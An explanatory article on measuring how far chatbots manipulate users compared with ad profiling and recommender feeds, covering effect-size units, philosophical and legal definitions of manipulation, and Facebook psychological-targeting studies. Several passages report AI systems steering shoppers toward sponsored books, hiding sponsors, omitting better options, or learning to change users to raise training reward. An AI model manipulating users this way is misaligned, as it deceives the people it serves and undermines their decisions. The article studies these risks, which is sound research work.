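# Measuring how far AI systems manipulate users' behaviour, compared with earlier profiling and recommendation methods

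## What is being compared, and the units used to compare it

Companies and political campaigns have long used personal data to target their attempts to influence what people buy, believe and do. Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, for instance by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their biases. Until recently, software used for persuasion chose among existing messages, posts and products. Conversational AI, meaning a language model that exchanges messages with a user, can write new messages in response to what the user says.

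Published estimates of how much that adds range from no detectable difference to a near tripling. Some of the spread comes from what researchers chose to compare and the units they reported. Most experiments also measure persuasion in general, so deciding whether a particular influence was manipulation takes a further test.

### One purchase, three methods

A publisher who wants a shopper to buy a particular novel as an e-book could advertise to her, get the novel placed high in whatever she browses, or have a chatbot discuss it with her. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment on a similar choice, in which 2,012 American e-book readers each picked one title from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books had a hidden "sponsored" status.

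Advertising of this sort starts from profiling, which means inferring a person's traits, interests or vulnerabilities from data about them. Meta's Instagram describes two steps. The advertiser first selects an audience by age, location or interests, or supplies a list of existing customers and asks for people who resemble them. Each time there is space for an ad on someone's screen, an auction then selects the eligible ad with the highest combined score for the advertiser's bid, the ad's quality and the "estimated action rate", a prediction of how likely that person is to do what the advertiser wants. The prediction may draw on the person's activity on and off Meta's services. Microtargeting means using a person's profile to choose which of several versions of an ad to show them. The system can choose only among the versions the publisher has written, and a reader who wonders whether the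 book is too long cannot get an answer from the ad.

A recommender system ranks existing items for each user. The social network X published the code of its main feed in January 2026, and X (2026) explains the scoring. A model takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for each candidate post, the probability of fifteen different actions. The score is a weighted sum:

Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

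Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −50 for a block, a post with predicted probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.1% scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.25. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement of this kind, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), although the full formulas often have hundreds more terms. A bookshop would presumably give purchases more weight than replies. In both settings, the software controls the order of the items, and therefore which ones people see, but it does not change the text of a post or the description of a novel.

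A chatbot can vary every word of its replies. If the shopper asks for something to read on a long train journey, it can vary which books it names, how warmly it describes each one and how it responds when she objects. Its data are what she types and, if the product has a memory, what she typed in earlier chats. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that natural language and personalisation make assistants more useful but also leave people more open to inappropriate influence.

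A chatbot's goal is harder to state than an ad auction's because both the developer who trains the model and the business that deploys it can shape that goal. OpenAI, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), describes its answers as optimised for what is most helpful to the user. Training on human feedback can still reward influence that no designer intended, since a system scored on approval, clicks or watch time may score higher by changing the user, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). The deploying business can then add another goal through written instructions. In the book experiment, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored title when the chatbot listed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% did when it was instructed to steer people towards those titles. The models and the interface were the same in both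 cases, so a persuasion figure applies to a model together with its instructions.

Some commercial products combine profiling with conversation. OpenAI matches the ads in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads, and displays them separately from the answer. This is profile-based advertising, even though it appears in a chatbot. In September 2026 the company began testing Sponsored Agents, which open a chat with a business-sponsored agent after the user clicks an ad. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the company labels these chats and keeps them separate from the user's original conversation. Because Sponsored Agents use profiling to select the user and conversation to sell to them, a study of either method alone would give an incomplete estimate of the effect.

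### Effect per contact, reach, cost and harm

A claim such as "AI is three times as manipulative as advertising" could refer to how much one exposure changes a person, how many people the method reaches, the cost of changing one person's mind, or how much damage results. A method can rank above another on one of these measures and below it on a different one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the first three for American politics and shows how much the resulting comparisons can differ.

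In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a human advocate each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. Participants had to sit through the one they received. Because people ignore ads outside a survey, the researchers assumed that a real video ad would keep 1% of the 5-point effect, or 0.05 points per view. At $50 per thousand views, one view costs $0.05, so one persuaded voter costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100. For the chatbot, they kept the full 5 points. Recruiting someone into a conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, which gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

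On these numbers, a conversation has a hundred times the effect of an ad view and is moderately cheaper per persuaded voter. But advertising could persuade more people in total because it reaches more of them. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and persuade about 21,000 of them, whereas the survey platform Prolific has around 110,000 active American users, of whom conversations could persuade about 5,500.

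The cost comparison depends heavily on the 1% figure, which was the lowest guess among the twelve experts the researchers consulted. Using the median guess of 14% would lower the ad's cost to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they discounted the ad heavily and the chatbot not at all. The comparison also depends on what counts as a contact. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends a starting maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click, and clicking an ad is a much more deliberate act than having a video play.

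The limit on reach may also be loosening. Chen and colleagues had to coax people into talking to an unfamiliar chatbot, while ChatGPT now reaches 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). That number is an upper bound on exposure to persuasion, since most of those conversations involve no attempt to persuade.

Harm needs to be measured separately from effect size, because effects of the same size can do different amounts of harm. Carroll and colleagues treat harm as a separate dimension of manipulation. Under one definition they discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. A shopper whom a chatbot steers from one good novel to another loses little, but the same effect per contact in pension advice could cost her a great deal.

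### How to read an effect size

Measuring any of the quantities above requires knowing what people would have done anyway. *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of an academic feed on the social network Bluesky, found that posts nearer the top got markedly more likes and reposts. Position may have caused some of the difference, but platforms generally put the most relevant items first, so popular posts would tend to be near the top even if position had no effect.

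Random assignment breaks this link. If 600 of 2,000 shoppers are keen readers and a coin toss for each shopper splits them into two groups, each group gets about 300 keen readers. Traits that nobody measured also split about evenly. The control group goes without the influence being tested. If 20% of the control group buys the novel and 25% of the other group does, the effect is 5 percentage points. Platforms can run such tests at very large scale. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, researchers removed personal data from the recommendations of 555,800 randomly chosen customers of the Chinese retailer Alibaba.

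The book experiment used chance twice, once to assign people to an interface and once to decide which books were sponsored. Because a random fifth of the books were sponsored, about 20% of choices should land on them with no promotion at all. In a conventional search page with sponsored books moved up the results, 22.4% of participants chose one. With the persuading chatbot, 61.2% did. The same pair of percentages yields very different headlines:

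| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 61.2 − 22.4 | 38.8 |
| Ratio of rates | 61.2 ÷ 22.4 | 2.7 |
| Odds ratio | (61.2 ÷ 38.8) ÷ (22.4 ÷ 77.6) | 5.5 |
| Standard deviations | 0.388 ÷ √(0.224 × 0.776) | 0.93 |
| Ratio of gains over chance | (61.2 − 20) ÷ (22.4 − 20) | 17 |

"Nearly three times" correctly describes the second row, but that row compares how often people chose sponsored books, including the fifth who would have done so anyway. Subtracting that fifth from both rates gives the ratio of the two influences, which is 17. That ratio is not safe to report either, because the search page's gain of 2.4 points was too small to distinguish from chance, and dividing by a number that might be zero can produce almost any result. The difference in percentage points is the safest of the five measures to report, preferably with both original percentages.

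An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another, where odds are the share who do something divided by the share who do not. Statistical models produce it naturally, but readers often mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. An odds ratio of 1.48 corresponds to a rise from 50% to about 60%, but from 2% to only about 3%. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports one persuasion effect as both an odds ratio of 1.48 and a difference of 3.5 percentage points, and the odds ratio sounds considerably larger.

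Standard deviations are useful when the outcome is a rating. Chen and colleagues' chatbot moved opinion by 0.363 points on a five-point scale. If answers typically spread by 1.2 points around their average (an assumed figure), the effect is 0.363 ÷ 1.2 = 0.30 standard deviations. The effect size in these units depends on the sample as well as on the influence. If the participants had agreed more closely beforehand, with a spread of 0.6 points, the same shift would be about 0.6 standard deviations.

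The intention-to-treat effect averages over everyone assigned to a condition, including those the message never reached. When Chen and colleagues advertised on Meta, offering $1 for a chat, 8,253 users saw the ad and 73 exchanged at least two statements with the bot. If each chat moves support by 5 points, the average across everyone who saw the invitation is 5 × 73 ÷ 8,253, or 0.04 points. The researchers assumed about the same effect for a single view of a video ad, so the chatbot's hundredfold advantage per conversation disappears when the people who declined to talk are counted.

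### Clicks, attitudes and purchases

Converting every result to standard deviations puts them on a common scale, but they still measure different things. Studies of older methods usually report clicks, because platforms record them automatically. Many AI experiments report stated attitudes, because questionnaires cost little to run. To compare the two, an analyst has to decide how large a change in attitude is equivalent to a given change in clicks, and the result may depend more on that decision than on either experiment.

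If an ad doubles clicks on the novel from 1% to 2% of viewers, and one in twenty people who click buys it, purchases rise by 0.05 percentage points. If a chatbot raises the share of shoppers who say they will buy from 30% to 40%, and one in ten of the newly willing follows through, purchases rise by 1 percentage point, twenty times the ad's effect. If only one in two hundred follows through, the chatbot raises purchases by 0.05 points, the same as the ad.

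The evidence gives little reason to assume that one of these outcomes leads to another at a fixed rate. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used experimental variation in an online ranking and found that an offer's position affected whether shoppers looked at it, but not whether they bought it once they had looked. Clicks are also an uncertain guide to what people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter users did not prefer the political posts that engagement-based ranking selected for them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that the feeds young adults arranged for themselves were less like the engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were.

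Inferring behaviour from attitudes is no more reliable. In their cost estimates, Chen and colleagues count changed survey answers about a policy as votes and call the respondents "persuaded voters". Even a choice with something at stake can be ambiguous. Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 to give up the book they had picked, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between conditions. The chatbot had a very large effect on which book people picked but no detectable effect on how many valued it above a dollar, so the reported effect depends on whether an analyst counts selections or books kept.

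The book experiment avoids the conversion problem by measuring the same outcome in every group. The older method it tested was paid placement in search results, which responded to what participants typed and used no profile of them. The 22.4% is therefore a benchmark for sponsored search. The experiment did not measure how a well-targeted ad or a personalised ranking would have done on the same task.

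## Deciding what counts as manipulation

If a bookseller's chatbot persuades a shopper to buy a novel, the sale is easy to record. Whether the chatbot manipulated her depends on other facts, such as what she knew about its instructions and whether she came away with a false idea of the book. Definitions of manipulation differ over which of these facts matter, so researchers need to choose a definition before they decide what to record.

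Three cases illustrate the differences. The first is a matched ad. A publisher infers from a woman's online activity that she is introverted and shows her an advertisement that presents a novel as company for a quiet evening, while extraverts see a version set in a lively book club. The second is an engagement-ranked feed, which places angry posts near the top of her screen because she tends to reply to them. The third is a sponsored chatbot instructed to promote one publisher's novel. Everything it tells her is true, but it leaves out a cheaper novel that suits her better and does not mention the sponsor.

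### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Offering someone reasons or incentives appeals openly to her ability to decide. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, but she still understands what is happening, whereas manipulation relies on her not understanding it. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses such as cognitive biases or emotional states, and can be more effective if they target a particular person's weaknesses, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

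An influence can be open in this sense even if the person knows nothing about the psychology behind it. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can guess roughly who put it there and why. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to move people from smoking to drinking, the same picture would be a hidden influence. A study using this definition therefore has to record what participants assume about the source and purpose of a message, and whether they are right.

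Showing that someone was manipulated also requires establishing intent and effect. Susser and colleagues hold that the influencer must intend the influence to be hidden. They also call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that an attempt manipulates someone only if it affects their decision, just as a lie deceives someone only if they believe it. Because such effects are often impossible to trace, they mostly assess "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation. On this basis they judge Cambridge Analytica's targeted political advertising manipulative, while treating its effectiveness as unknown. They do not regard Uber's practice of automatically queuing a driver's next ride as clearly manipulative, because drivers can see what it does.

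The main objection is that some familiar forms of manipulation are not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who recognises a guilt trip either cannot resist it, which makes it coercion, or gives in for a bad reason. Researchers who accepted this reply would not count a companion chatbot as manipulative for openly making its users feel guilty about logging off.

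### Induced mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle focuses instead on what happens in the target's mind. On his 1996 account, manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not fit the situation. A person can also give too much attention to something that matters little to the choice. Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" extends the idea to pressure, arguing that nagging and similar tactics work by getting people to act against their better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether pressure works this way.

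False beliefs are relatively easy to measure. A researcher can ask shoppers about a novel's price, length and alternatives, then compare their errors with those of a control group. Emotions and attention are harder to measure this way because someone has to decide how much fear a risk deserves or how much attention a post deserves. Philosophers also disagree about whether to apply the influencer's own standard or an objective one. A salesperson who sincerely repeats a false claim has not manipulated anyone by the first standard, but may have by the second.

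Susser and colleagues think this approach misclassifies cases in both directions. If friends parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink, they give her a desire she has reason not to have, but they do it openly. If they secretly arrange for her to see articles about alcohol and weight gain, they lead her to a better decision by her own standards, but she would feel manipulated if she found out.

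### Systems that nobody designed to manipulate

Both accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. Software that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most could end up using a tactic that would count as manipulative if a person had chosen it. Philosophers have suggested dropping the intent requirement, denying that such software manipulates, or holding its designers responsible for carelessness.

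Carroll and colleagues break the problem into four dimensions, which a researcher can examine separately:

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for one by drawing a diagram of what the system's choices affect. In the feed, the choice of posts may affect the woman's mood, which affects how often she replies, which affects the reward. The diagram cannot show whether the system has learned to use that route.
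- **Intent.** Carroll and colleagues use this word for behaviour that follows from a reasoning or planning process about how to reach an objective, without implying that the system has a mind. One possible test is to change the consequences of the influence and see whether the system adapts. Researchers have not agreed on a standard method.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers can ask her, but she may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt her to agree that it influenced her.
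- **Harm.** Judging harm depends on how the person would have changed without the system. For a feed, "without the system" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each baseline may give a different answer.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine the four into a single definition, although they think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, a person who knows about an influence and accepts it is being persuaded, and a person who knows about it but does not accept it is being coerced.

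### Process harm and outcome harm

Harm can come from the way an influence works or from what it leads to. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues call these process harm and outcome harm in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). If an AI system uses sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily and she then develops an eating disorder, that is an outcome harm without a process harm. If the system had instead frightened her with invented risks, it would have caused a process harm by damaging her ability to decide for herself, even if her health improved.

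Under one definition, manipulative output is text that is likely to influence people by exploiting cognitive biases or mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Researchers can apply much of this definition to a transcript without knowing what the system's developer intended. Mixed cases are common, however. In the same conversation, a fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame a client about his body.

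El-Sayed and colleagues also rank persuasive mechanisms by their risk of process harm, with deception and tactics such as fearmongering highest and personalisation lowest. Someone arguing for taking the train can stress speed to one person and carbon emissions to another without weakening either person's reasoning. Personalisation can still make a manipulative tactic more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

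In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm, and efficacy, how much people's beliefs or behaviour change relative to a control group, as a proxy for outcome harm. In their experiments at Google DeepMind, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so researchers who measure only one cannot infer the other. Efficacy is also an imperfect proxy for harm, because people may be better off for having changed their minds.

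### The legal test in the EU

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act sets a much higher bar. Its main prohibition on manipulation has four parts, and all of them must hold:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
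3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A companion prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

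The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published draft guidelines on them two days later, and the final *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are dated 29 July 2025. The guidelines offer legal explanations and practical examples but are not binding. The Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

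Experiments can provide only part of the evidence for this test. Random assignment can show that a chatbot changed the decisions of five people in every hundred, but not which five. The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle, because researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller effects for this reason. They add that harms too small to matter much to one person could still be serious across a society. A positive result in such an experiment does not establish a breach of Article 5, though a system below the legal threshold may still manipulate people.

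### Deliberative polling as a standard

Another approach is to compare AI's influence with a form of influence that most people would accept as fair. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the participants again. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the resulting changes of opinion as its standard. This standard is attractive because people can accept the process as legitimate without agreeing on which way opinion ought to move.

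The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting, and chatbot design. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of six language models. About three quarters discussed a policy topic with a model given minimal instructions to act as a discussion partner, and the rest chatted about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change of opinion after the conversations with the average change in the original poll.

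Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), where p is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed. The researchers found no significant association in the travel group, and they conclude that discussing the issues produced the match. However, the travel group was about a third as large, which weakens the comparison because a real association would have been harder to detect there.

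The polls reduced the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, one measure of polarisation, by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while the conversations did not reliably change it. The overall spread of opinion narrowed in the polls and widened after the conversations, although the widening was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear, but their analysis does not confirm this.

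The researchers acknowledge several objections to the standard. Someone has to choose the experts and the briefing materials, and no choice is entirely neutral. The idea of legitimate influence behind the polls comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers excluded immigration. A chatbot might also give people better information than a poll did, in which case the standard would wrongly count the difference against the chatbot.

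Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that two processes can move opinion in the same direction by different means, which is the more serious problem for measuring manipulation. A chatbot that invented statistics would score well if the false numbers moved people's opinions in the same direction as the poll did. The benchmark can flag influence in a suspicious direction, such as towards the interests of the company that built the model, but it cannot identify the tactics used.

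### The three cases compared

The definitions give different verdicts on the matched ad, the feed and the sponsored chatbot:

| Standard | Matched ad | Engagement-ranked feed | Sponsored chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Manipulative practice if she does not realise the publisher matched it to her personality | Doubtful, since the platform may not intend to hide anything | Manipulative practice while the sponsorship is hidden |
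| Noggle | Only if it induces a mistake, such as unwarranted fear | Possibly, if it draws too much attention to angry posts, but intent is unclear | Yes, if it is meant to leave her thinking no other book suits her better |
| Carroll and colleagues | Covert, with little harm; the intent is the advertiser's | Incentive present; intent and harm hard to establish | Covert, with little harm; the aim comes from instructions |
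| El-Sayed and colleagues | No, unless the wording exploits a bias or misleads | Outside their scope, which is generated text | Yes, if the omission is likely to impair her decision |
| AI Act, Article 5 | No, since significant harm is unlikely | Only with a prohibited technique and likely significant harm | No for a novel, possibly for a pension |
| Hewitt and colleagues | No verdict, since no poll covers novels | Testable only on issues that a poll has covered | No verdict on novels; on a polled policy, the direction of influence decides |

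The definitions differ most clearly on the matched ad. Susser and colleagues treat secret tailoring as itself a reason to call the ad manipulative, while El-Sayed and colleagues hold that tailoring carries little process harm and that the content of the message matters more. A researcher using Susser's definition would ask viewers whether they knew why they were seeing the ad, whereas one using El-Sayed's would examine the wording and might find nothing wrong with it.

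Manipulation is difficult to identify in a recommendation feed because the harm may come from the order of the posts, while each post is written by a different person with different aims. A transcript-based measure cannot be applied because the ranking system produces no text of its own to code. Evidence about the system's incentives is easier to obtain, but Carroll and colleagues caution that an incentive alone does not establish manipulation.

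Under most of these definitions, the chatbot can be manipulative even if everything it says is true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop a friend from boarding a plane by telling him about real recent crashes. El-Sayed and colleagues list the selective use of facts among the ways of altering a person's choices, a group they place at intermediate risk. Clearly disclosing the chatbot's sponsor would change some verdicts more than others. The influence would no longer be hidden in the way that matters to Susser and colleagues, but the shopper could still leave with the false belief that no other book suited her better.

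The choice of definition can therefore reverse a comparison between AI and advertising. For example, a chatbot might disclose its sponsor but exaggerate the novel's merits. A measure based on hidden tailoring would count the matched ad as manipulation but might exclude this chatbot, while a measure based on misleading content would do the opposite.

### Why most "manipulation" figures measure persuasion

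Most experiments report efficacy, which combines the effects of everything in the conversation, including accurate information, sound arguments, flattery and false claims. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, even though they instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition. The 38.8-point gap between the persuading chatbot and the search page in the book experiment is also an estimate of overall persuasion.

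Counting the manipulative tactics in a conversation does not show whether they changed the person's mind, because accurate information in the same conversation may have done so. To measure a tactic's effect, researchers need to vary it at random and keep everything else the same. Suppose that 20% of a control group choose a sponsored novel, 40% choose it after a chatbot describes it accurately, and 46% choose it when the chatbot also falsely claims that the price is about to rise. The second chatbot increases the share who choose the novel by 26 percentage points, but the false claim accounts for only 6 points of that increase.

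Researchers can test for hidden influence in a similar way, by telling a random half of the participants about the sponsor before they start. If fewer of the informed participants choose the novel, part of the original effect depended on concealment. The estimate of that part may be too high, though, because people who learn about a sponsor may also start to distrust true statements.

Results for older methods have the same limitation. A targeted ad may sell more copies of a novel because it exploits a weakness or because it reaches people who like that kind of book, and sales figures do not separate the two. Suppose an ad raises purchases by 2 percentage points and a chatbot raises them by 6, with manipulative tactics accounting for half of the ad's effect and a tenth of the chatbot's. The chatbot is three times as persuasive, but its manipulative effect is 0.6 points, compared with 1 point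 for the ad.

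## What profile-based targeting achieved

In the 2010s researchers showed that software could predict personal traits from Facebook data with moderate accuracy. The evidence that targeting people with such predictions changes their behaviour is weaker, and most of the effects are small in absolute terms. Predicting traits accurately does not guarantee that targeting will work. A publisher could identify introverts accurately but sell no more books by tailoring advertisements to them, because introverts may respond to the same advertisement as everyone else.

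### Predicting traits from Facebook Likes

A Facebook Like is a click that records a user's approval of something, such as a band, a film or a brand. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) analysed the Likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who averaged about 170 each. Most had also taken a 20-question personality test.

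The researchers put the Likes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each of the 55,814 Likes. They compressed the columns into 100 summary variables, which capture Likes that tend to occur together, and fitted a regression to predict each trait from those variables. To check accuracy, they fitted the model on nine tenths of the volunteers and predicted the traits of the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had predicted everyone's traits.

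For traits with two categories, the model's score was how often it correctly sorted a pair of people, one drawn at random from each category. Guessing would score 50%. The model scored 95% for African Americans and white Americans, 93% for men and women, 88% for gay and heterosexual men, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. It scored only 60% for whether someone's parents had separated before the person turned 21. Many of the clues were not obvious. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was a Like for "Curly Fries".

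With a score of 88%, the model can correctly classify roughly 80% of gay men and 80% of other men at a single cut-off. In this sample, 4.3% of the men were gay, or 43 in every 1,000. The model would flag 34 of those 43, but also 191 of the 957 others, so only about 15% of the flagged men would be gay, not 88%. That might satisfy an advertiser, since the flagged group contains more than three times the usual share of gay men, but the label would be wrong for most of the individuals in it.

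Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.43 for openness to experience and 0.40 for extraversion. A correlation of 0.40 means that the predictions account for 16% of the variation between people. This was partly because the personality test was inconsistent, and people who took it twice got different scores. For openness, the correlation between their two scores was only 0.50.

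In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and David Stillwell compared computer predictions of users' personalities with the judgements of people who knew them. Among 86,220 volunteers who took a 100-question personality test, predictions from Facebook Likes correlated at 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, while ratings by their Facebook friends correlated at 0.49. Only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy, according to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality*.

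Advertisers usually know something about people already, so the value of a profile depends on what it adds. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. Adding the Facebook data to ordinary demographic information explained a further 6% to 16% of the variation in income. None of these studies tested whether using the predictions could change people's behaviour.

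### Turning a profile into sales

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran that test in three Facebook campaigns that together reached about 3.7 million people (*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, 2017). Facebook let advertisers target people by their Likes but not directly by personality, so the researchers used an existing database to find which Likes were most common among introverts and extraverts. People who Liked the science-fiction series "Stargate", for example, tended to be introverted, and people who Liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. Matz and colleagues regard their results as a conservative estimate because the method used a single Like per person, which is much cruder than the models described above.

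The first campaign promoted a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers wrote some ads for introverts and others for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both audiences. A campaign for a crossword app used the same design with openness to experience, the trait that separates people who like novelty from people who prefer the familiar. For a puzzle game, the researchers found that the company's existing target audience was introverted on average, and compared the standard text ("Ready? FIRE!") with a calmer one that presented the game as a way to wind down after a hard day.

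The paper's summary reports up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases. Dividing the clicks and sales by the number of people reached gives the absolute rates:

| Campaign | Outcome | Mismatched or standard ad | Matched ad | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Clicks | 0.331% | 0.330% | None | 1.00 |
| Beauty retailer | Purchases | 0.0098% | 0.0151% | 0.005 pp | 1.54 |
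| Crossword app | Clicks | 1.11% | 1.52% | 0.41 pp | 1.37 |
| Crossword app | Installations | 0.51% | 0.66% | 0.15 pp | 1.30 |
| Puzzle game | Clicks | 0.56% | 0.73% | 0.17 pp | 1.30 |
| Puzzle game | Installations | 0.32% | 0.37% | 0.05 pp | 1.15 |

The "50% more purchases" came from the beauty campaign, where 238 of about 1.58 million women bought something after a matched ad and 152 of about 1.55 million did after a mismatched one. That is roughly one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. The retailer could still profit from a difference that small, because it spent about £1,900 on each kind of ad, or about £8 per purchase for matched ads and £13 for mismatched ones.

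The comparison with mismatched ads also overstates the benefit of targeting, because an advertiser without personality data would choose one ad for everyone. In the crossword campaign, showing everyone the ad written for people low in openness would probably have worked just as well as targeting. People low in openness installed the app far more often after seeing that ad (0.96%) than after seeing the one written for people high in openness (0.41%). People high in openness also installed it slightly more often after seeing the ad written for the opposite type (0.53%) than after seeing their own (0.48%).

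In the beauty campaign, the ads written for introverts sold better overall. Among extraverts, those ads produced about 11 purchases per 100,000 women, compared with 14 for the ads written for extraverts. If the audiences were the same size, matching ads to personality would have gained about 1.5 purchases per 100,000 over showing everyone the introverts' ads, compared with the five it gained over mismatching. A simple significance test on the extraverts' figures gives p = 0.09, so chance could plausibly explain even the smaller gain. However, an advertiser would have to run a test to find out which ads sold better overall.

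The puzzle-game campaign had only one audience, so its calmer text may have worked better for everyone. Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that this does not explain the whole difference.

### Who chose the audience for each ad

A more basic objection concerns the way Facebook delivers advertisements. In 2018, Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson argued that the campaigns were not randomised experiments, because the platform's algorithm helped decide who saw each ad. The problem arises in four steps:

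1. The researchers give Facebook two ads for the same audience, such as women whose Likes suggest introversion.
2. Facebook does not toss a coin for each woman, because its auction favours the ad with the higher estimated action rate for her.
3. The introverted women who see one ad may therefore differ from the introverted women who see the other, for instance in age or in how often they buy cosmetics.
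4. A difference in purchases may then come from the women, the ads or both.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that, whichever ad they see, keen cosmetics buyers purchase at a rate of 40 per 100,000 and other women at a rate of 5 per 100,000. If keen buyers make up 30% of the women who see the matched ad but only 10% of those who see the mismatched ad, the ads will produce 15.5 and 8.5 purchases per 100,000 respectively. The matched ad will appear about 80% more effective, even though both ads are equally persuasive. The actual rates among introverted women were 15.9 for the matched ad and 8.1 for the mismatched ad.

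Braun and Schwartz (2021) call this problem "divergent delivery", meaning that different ads in the same test reach different mixes of people. There is a possible sign of it in the published figures. In the crossword campaign's low-openness audience, the matched ad reached 18,210 people and the mismatched ad only 8,926. Random assignment with equal chances would have produced groups of nearly equal size, so the ads were not assigned that way. However, the imbalance does not show that the two groups differed in their interest in crosswords.

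In *Reply to Eckles et al* (2018), Matz and colleagues agreed that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but argued that the algorithms were unlikely to explain their particular pattern of results. The design does rule out some alternatives. A better beauty ad would have done better with both audiences, and an audience keener to buy would have bought more whichever ad it saw, so neither would have favoured matching. The effects also remained after the researchers controlled for age. But an algorithm that selects different people for each ad can produce a matching effect by itself, and controlling for age removes only the differences in age. The campaigns therefore provide suggestive evidence that matching works, but not a reliable estimate of how large its effect is.

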